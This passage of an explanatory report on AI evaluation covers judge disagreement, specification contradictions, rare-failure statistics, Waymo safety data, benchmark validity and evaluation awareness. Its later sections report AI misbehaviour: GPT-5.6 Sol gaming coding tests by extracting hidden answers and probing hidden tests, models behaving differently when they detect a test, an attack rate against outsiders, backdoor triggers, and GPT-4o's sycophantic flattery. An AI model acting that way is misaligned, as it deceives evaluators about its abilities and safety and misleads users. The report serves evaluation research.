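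The judges often disagreed with one another as well. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Any two of them agreed on about 72 percent of answers on average, which sounds high, but judges with those flagging rates would agree on about 52 percent by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement P with the chance agreement Pₑ:

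κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ) = (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. A second judge objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. In another case, a user asked the model to retell her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. The model refused, and the judges disagreed about whether the Model Spec required it to comply.

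Zhang and colleagues checked cases of disagreement and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than from oversights. People might agree more or less often than these three models did. Researchers would have to ask people to find out, because a low kappa can also mean that the judges misread the text.

### Auditing the text itself

Xie and colleagues point out that models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about a document. Outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, so five failures may reflect the training rather than the document. A search for disagreement will also miss a contradiction if all the models resolve it in the same way.

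They therefore looked for contradictions in the text. They recorded each rule with its authority level, the condition P under which it applies and the behaviour Q it requires. Two rules i and j at the same level are inconsistent if there is a possible situation s in which

Pᵢ(s) and Pⱼ(s) both hold, but no answer satisfies both Qᵢ(s) and Qⱼ(s)

even after taking into account the document's examples and exceptions. One such pair concerns code. A model that transforms a user's text must leave everything else unchanged, and code meant for use should run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code back. If the model corrects the error, it changes something the user didn't ask it to change. If it leaves the error, it returns code that doesn't run.

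The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so Xie and colleagues grouped related rules into 32 sets and had a language model search each set for conflicts. The model had to describe a concrete situation for each conflict. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

Five contradictions are few for such a long document, and OpenAI can repair them by adding exceptions. But the search considered only conflicts between rules at the same level, and nobody knows how many contradictions it missed. Rules can also be consistent and still too vague to settle a case. The judges' disagreements suggest that vagueness is the larger problem. It is also harder to repair, because every clarification introduces new words that somebody has to interpret.

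### From ordinary language to formulas

To prove that a model obeys a guideline, someone has to translate the guideline into a formal language. Xie and colleagues chose not to, because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", along with defaults and exceptions. Simpler requirements can go wrong in translation too. Suppose an agent must log in before it reads customer data. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, a correct version is

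¬read W login

which means that no reading occurs until a login has occurred. A careless translator might write

G(login → F read)

which means that every login is eventually followed by a read. This is a perfectly well-formed formula. An agent that reads the data, logs in and reads again satisfies it, although the agent has broken the original rule. A verifier would report no violation.

According to Dantas and colleagues, language models often make errors of this kind. They cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which a model translates the description of a planning problem into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o's translations were well formed 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best model trained specially for the task got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time.

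GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. The figures also come from a single benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. Still, the researchers could count the errors in Planetarium only because each problem came with a correct translation. A company that translates its own safety requirements has no correct translation to compare against, so it would see only that the formulas were well formed.

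Some tools reduce these errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. Others, such as Hickey's Salt method, restate the formal version in simpler terms for a person to check. Dantas and colleagues found no method that guarantees that the formal version has the right meaning.

### Comparing specifications with real incidents

Both sides have argued mainly from examples, with supporters choosing cryptographic keys and critics choosing viruses. In a fairer test, developers would publish every formal property they would want to prove if proof took no effort, and they would do so before the model goes into use. Independent reviewers would later check whether each harmful incident had broken one of those properties. They would also count the harmless actions that the properties would have prohibited, because a property that prohibited all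 actions would be broken in every incident.

Better provers could have prevented the harmful incidents that broke a published property, but not the others. The share that broke one will probably differ by application. For example, developers might anticipate most of the ways an agent could misuse a company's network but hardly any of the ways medical advice could mislead a patient.

Errors in translation are easier to study. Several engineers could independently formalise the same requirement, and a solver could check whether their formulas are equivalent. Where they differ, the solver would return a situation that one formula allows and another prohibits. For the reactor, it might have returned an open valve and a rising temperature, which an engineer would have recognised at once as dangerous. This method can't find a misunderstanding that all the engineers share.

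Researchers could ask people to judge disputed answers using written guidelines. The researchers could then rewrite the passages that caused disagreement and test the new wording on new cases. If agreement rises with each revision, the guidelines are becoming more precise. If it stops rising while people still disagree about what a good answer would be, the disagreement is about values, and clearer wording won't resolve it.

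## How much can tests show about rare failures?

People may disagree about what makes a good summary, but almost everyone agrees that an AI agent shouldn't attack outside companies. Testers can count violations of a rule like this, but if violations are rare, they may not see any. They then have to work out how much they can conclude from a clean record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the solution of

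(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The company that wanted to limit its agent's attacks on outsiders to one run in 10,000 would therefore need about 30,000 runs without an attack. Souly and colleagues ran each model about 500 times, so even if they had seen no failures, they could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.6 percent.

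To support a claim that a model fails at most once per million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. Even that rate is high for a popular product, because a billion uses a day would produce 1,000 failures daily.

To be likely to pass such a test, a system has to fail much less often than the claim states. A system that fails once per million uses has a 5 percent chance of completing three million trials without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. If a single failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

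### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but near-copies of one prompt are not, and neither are several questions about one passage. Three million prompts made from 3,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, which would put the bound on the failure rate closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a million.

The trials must also come from the same mix of situations as real use. An update can change that mix, because people give a more capable model harder jobs and attackers try new tricks on it.

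The system must also stay the same, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every update. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nobody can predict how much damage it might do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the system for a long time without a failure.

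Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. Once in service, a model used a billion times a day reaches three million uses in about four minutes, but a person who spent one minute judging each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic checker that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound to 6/n. If a checker always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

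### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system at that limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They therefore don't consider the requirement excessive. It formally excludes software faults, which they think is unreasonable where engineers quantify every other risk.

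Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long the testing would take. Software doesn't wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate at all. They explain that inputs reach the software in an unpredictable order, which makes its failures unpredictable too. If a system receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is

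1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight at one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input, p, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testers who ran one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years on average. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate of p.

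Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may not save testers much time, because further testing brings diminishing returns. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

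Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a reasonable person should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand without one. Even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of such testing. Using a good development method adds only limited confidence. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so next time.

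Engineers could instead combine two programs written by different teams, so that the system fails only if both programs do. As in the hospital's assurance case, multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the failures occur only on a difficult 1 percent of inputs, where each program fails a tenth of the time. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but the programs actually fail together on one input in 10,000. Both papers cite experiments with separately written programs as evidence against assuming independence.

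These results concern extreme requirements, and testing is more useful for a component that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it to the same one-in-a-billion standard in 1.3 years, though they add that slow systems usually take much longer to test. A simple guard that intervenes a few times a year is still a far better candidate for testing than a flight controller.

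According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Driving as a test

Self-driving cars offer the best public record for comparing such calculations with experience. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the minimum test:

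3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a fatal crash. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20 percent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough for a comparable claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety through test drives before selling the cars.

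Ten years later, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the smaller figure with paying passengers. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a smaller outside analysis as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their main results are:

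| | Analysis by Waymo | Analysis by IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crash rates on non-freeway roads, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | About 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years |
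| Main outcomes | 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |

Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The insurers' result is also well outside sampling error. Carrier Management (2026) reports that it is based on 64 driverless crashes, which is 1.28 per million miles with a margin of error of about 0.3. Smart Cities Dive reports 4.06 per million miles for human drivers.

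The choice of comparison is more open to dispute. Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises their injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 percent that go unreported. The insurers' researchers had to judge from written accounts which of the robotaxis' many minor contacts a person would have reported. Results also vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports rates 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

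Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. Other critics object that the figures for human drivers include old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking. That objection doesn't matter to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver, but it matters a great deal to anyone judging the reliability of the learned software, because the record covers the whole car, including safeguards such as automatic braking.

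Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The rule of three shows how much each of those clean records is worth. Rates are per million miles:

| Area | Miles without such a crash | Human rate | Upper limit for Waymo (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

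The page lists reductions of 100 percent for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers is strong in Los Angeles, but the Austin data barely supports that claim. In Atlanta, Waymo's true crash rate could still be higher than the human rate, since average human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

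Kalra and Paddock's pessimism still holds for deaths alone. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The company added about 50 million miles in its latest quarter, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by several versions of its software, so it is weaker evidence about the current version than the same number of miles driven by that version alone.

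### Adding earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis implies that a short run without failures can justify high confidence only for someone who already had good reason to trust the system. Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief with new evidence, can take such reasons into account. But it usually requires an assessor to say, before the tests begin, how probable she considers every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend so much detail.

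Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only what the earlier evidence supports, for example that she is 90 percent sure the failure rate is at most one in ten million. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with her statement.

Let θ be her initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let q be the higher rate that she wants to rule out. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if she is right and just above q if she is wrong, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests. After n clean trials, her confidence that the rate is at most q is at least

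θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Suppose a tester wants 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is at most one in a million. Without earlier evidence, she needs about three million trials with no failures. If earlier evidence already gives her 90 percent confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million, she needs about 830,000. If it gives her only 50 percent confidence in that lower rate, she needs about 3.3 million, so it doesn't reduce the testing she needs.

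The method therefore works only if she can defend θ without using the same tests. A proof and a simple design might justify a θ of 90 percent for a small guard, but it is hard to think of anything that would justify that figure for a language model whose weights nobody can interpret.

The saving also disappears if a single trial fails. Her statement allows the failure rate to be zero if she is right. A failure rules out zero, so in the worst case she has no confidence left in the claim. To recover some, she would also need evidence for a lower limit on the failure rate.

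### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass or a fail is a crude result for a language model, because the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour in question. A developer can often calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word, without waiting for a failure.

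They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Let P(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they expect

−log P(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log P(n) by the same factor. Suppose the level is 10⁻⁴ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻³ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter twice more, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7, the level is 0.6 percent for one prompt in 10,000 and 2 percent for one in 100,000. The developer would have a warning even if every answer in the test had been harmless.

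Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among as many as 90,000 others. In most of this work, they measured the probability that the model being tested would produce one particular harmful sentence.

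The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they would falsely reassure a developer.

In a more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. But this required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in all, so the approach can still require a lot of testing. It also needs some prompts with a measurable chance of failure, because there is no curve to fit if every sampled answer is harmless.

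Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They didn't study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but a developer who tests 10,000 prompts before serving a billion has to extrapolate a hundred-thousandfold.

The method also assumes that mild and extreme cases lie on one smooth curve. Littlewood and Strigini considered such assumptions unusable for conventional software, where failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Language models may be smoother, as the successful forecasts suggest, but a backdoor would be an exception. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, the elicitation probabilities of the other prompts may not reveal the backdoor.

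### Keeping score

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only against prompts they could run themselves. A developer whose model is in use has billions of real prompts. Before each release, the developer could publish a forecast for each of several named behaviours, stating the number of uses it covers and a range of uncertainty. An outside group could later search the usage records for those behaviours and compare the results with the forecasts. The group would need to measure how often its checker misses a behaviour and separate the records by model version.

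Researchers could also plant triggers in some experimental models and give all the models to forecasters without telling them which have one. This would show whether the method fails on backdoors as badly as its smoothness assumption suggests.

The rule of three also applies to the forecasts. If none of 60 independent forecasts was too low by more than a factor of ten, the rate of such underestimates would be below about 5 percent. Sixty forecasts about closely related models from one company wouldn't be independent, so the record would have to include different developers, behaviours and kinds of use.

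## Does behaviour in tests carry over to use?

Test results can justify relying on a model only if it behaves in use as it did in the tests. More trials don't guarantee this, because a model could pass three million and still act differently with customers. Two models with equal test scores may behave differently in use. The test may measure something other than the quality it is named after, its scoring may be faulty, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

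### Equal scores, different models

Models often fail in use because their training data differ from the real world, as with the Covid-19 models that had learned to tell adults from children. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another cause. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't distinguish these models by their test scores, so arbitrary choices in training determine which one they get.

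A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits the data, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. In the first case about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5 percent. A forecaster who checks only the fit to early data can't tell which to expect.

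D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on altered ones.

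Accuracy also varied among ten copies of a model that D'Amour and colleagues trained to detect eye disease in retinal images. It varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital using that type of camera might get a better or worse copy by luck, and the developer's standard test wouldn't show which.

Another experiment produced 100 versions of a language model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

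These models are old and mostly small by present standards, and larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models became more alike again after diverging, while smaller ones never did. But the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and similar word probabilities don't guarantee similar behaviour in unusual situations.

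Further training can also bring the differences back. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two versions of one language model that both score 60 percent but give the same answer on only 20 percent of the items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three attempts to train a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, identical except for the random seed. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training method had. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, though with only three runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, despite their differences in accuracy.

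Developers release one set of weights and can test that set as thoroughly as they like, so underspecification mainly undermines the habit of applying old test results to a retrained model. Developers can also try to reduce the differences between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes correcting models in regions where equally accurate ones disagree, and reports less disagreement with competitive accuracy. But models that agree may all be wrong. Developers can also test only for differences they have thought of, and nobody would have discovered the camera problem without testing on images from another camera.

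### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, uses school word problems to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a program marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the expected one. A model that reasons well but writes the answer in an unexpected format loses points, so the score partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

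Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the designers of such benchmarks had dealt with problems like these. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it contained, how its designers scored the answers and what the designers concluded.

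Almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one of these areas:

| Question about the benchmark | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did the designers define what they wanted to measure? | 78.2% |
| If so, was the definition contested? | 47.8% of those |
| Did they use complete real-world tasks? | Less than 10% |
| Did they compare the results with a more realistic setting? | 31.2% |
| Did they report uncertainty or use a statistical test? | 16.0% |
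| Did they give any evidence of construct validity? | 53.4% |

In 12.3 percent of the papers, the designers used only questions that were easy to obtain, and in another 27 percent they used some questions of this kind. Such questions may not be representative. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, prohibits calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, on which language models do worse.

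The review found that the designers of nearly half of the benchmarks gave no evidence that their benchmarks were valid, though those benchmarks may still be valid. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Psychologists can check a test's validity without a perfect definition of the quality it is meant to measure. Its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this method to 56 AI benchmarks. If a test of medical reasoning ranked models in the same order as a general vocabulary test but differently from other medical tests, a hospital would have little reason to rely on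 it.

### Faulty answer keys

Even a well-chosen task is useless if the test oracle is wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of each problem and has to change the code to solve it. Its solution counts as correct if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers removed many faulty problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

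In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't. For instance, one set of tests required a new function to be named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests covered functions that the description had left out. One description called for repairing one fault, but the tests checked repairs to three.

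Other scores were too high because models had seen the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, but nobody could say how much of the rise came from better programming.

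OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reports a second audit. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

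If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark was tests that accept incomplete solutions. The earlier audit would probably have missed such faults because it covered only problems that a model often failed. OpenAI also has an interest in finding tests that underrate its models, but it published examples from the first audit that other programmers can check.

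*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows that testers often can't recognise an unclear task by checking whether a model's answers vary. It examines programming tasks whose descriptions leave out necessary details. In one collection, ten attempts produced ten programs that behaved identically for 50 to 73 percent of such tasks, depending on the model. The programs all followed the same reading of the task, which wasn't necessarily the one the tester intended.

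### How to score a model that cheats

When METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it had to decide whether cheating counts as success. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate solutions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

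The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these values a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. There were few long tasks to begin with, as only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

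People with different purposes could reasonably choose different rows. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because code written to fool a test is no use to its customers. Someone who wants to know whether a model could break into computers might count some of the same behaviour as a capability. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so results depend on more than the scoring rule.

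### One model, two scores

A language model needs a harness to play a game or edit a file. The harness is software that shows the model the current situation, carries out its decisions and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model scores higher if it solves them in few actions compared with human players.

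OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI changed the harness but not the model's weights. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them.

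The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

Many people then misread the result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol had earned that score in the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 percent. Astra still scored far higher, but the comparison exaggerated how much the model itself had improved.

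ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software may care more about the second result. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

In each of these cases, the task seemed clear, but the testers still had to specify what counted as success. They had to decide whether a repair needs a particular function name, whether an answer obtained by cheating counts, and whether the model or the harness should keep track of earlier moves. When testers leave such decisions unstated, the scoring program or the harness still contains a specification, but few readers look for it there.

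### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a record and calculated the share of answers that classified it as a test. From these shares they calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher share than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

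The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But the measurements depend partly on which model wrote the records. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every model rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Such differences explained about 11 percent of the variation in the models' judgments.

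A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. One way to find out is to read its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

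A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They compared the models' internal activity after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to build a simple detector. At the best layer, it distinguished real conversations from honesty tests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But when a separate model checked the answers, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them.

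The detector may respond partly to style, because people chatting with a model write differently from researchers designing a test. Its score for a prompt also hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. But when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the "evaluator" signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often, so the signal has some effect on what they write.

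Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test matters more than whether they recognise it. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in 2025 using models they had trained not to act covertly. The models acted covertly less often when they reasoned that they were being tested, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering their internal signals of test awareness.

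Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take a harmful action because nobody would really be hurt. GPT-6 Astra often suspected a simulation, so the 29 percent attack rate that AISI measured could be higher or lower than the rate in real use. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

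### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test can mislead a developer even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

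The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

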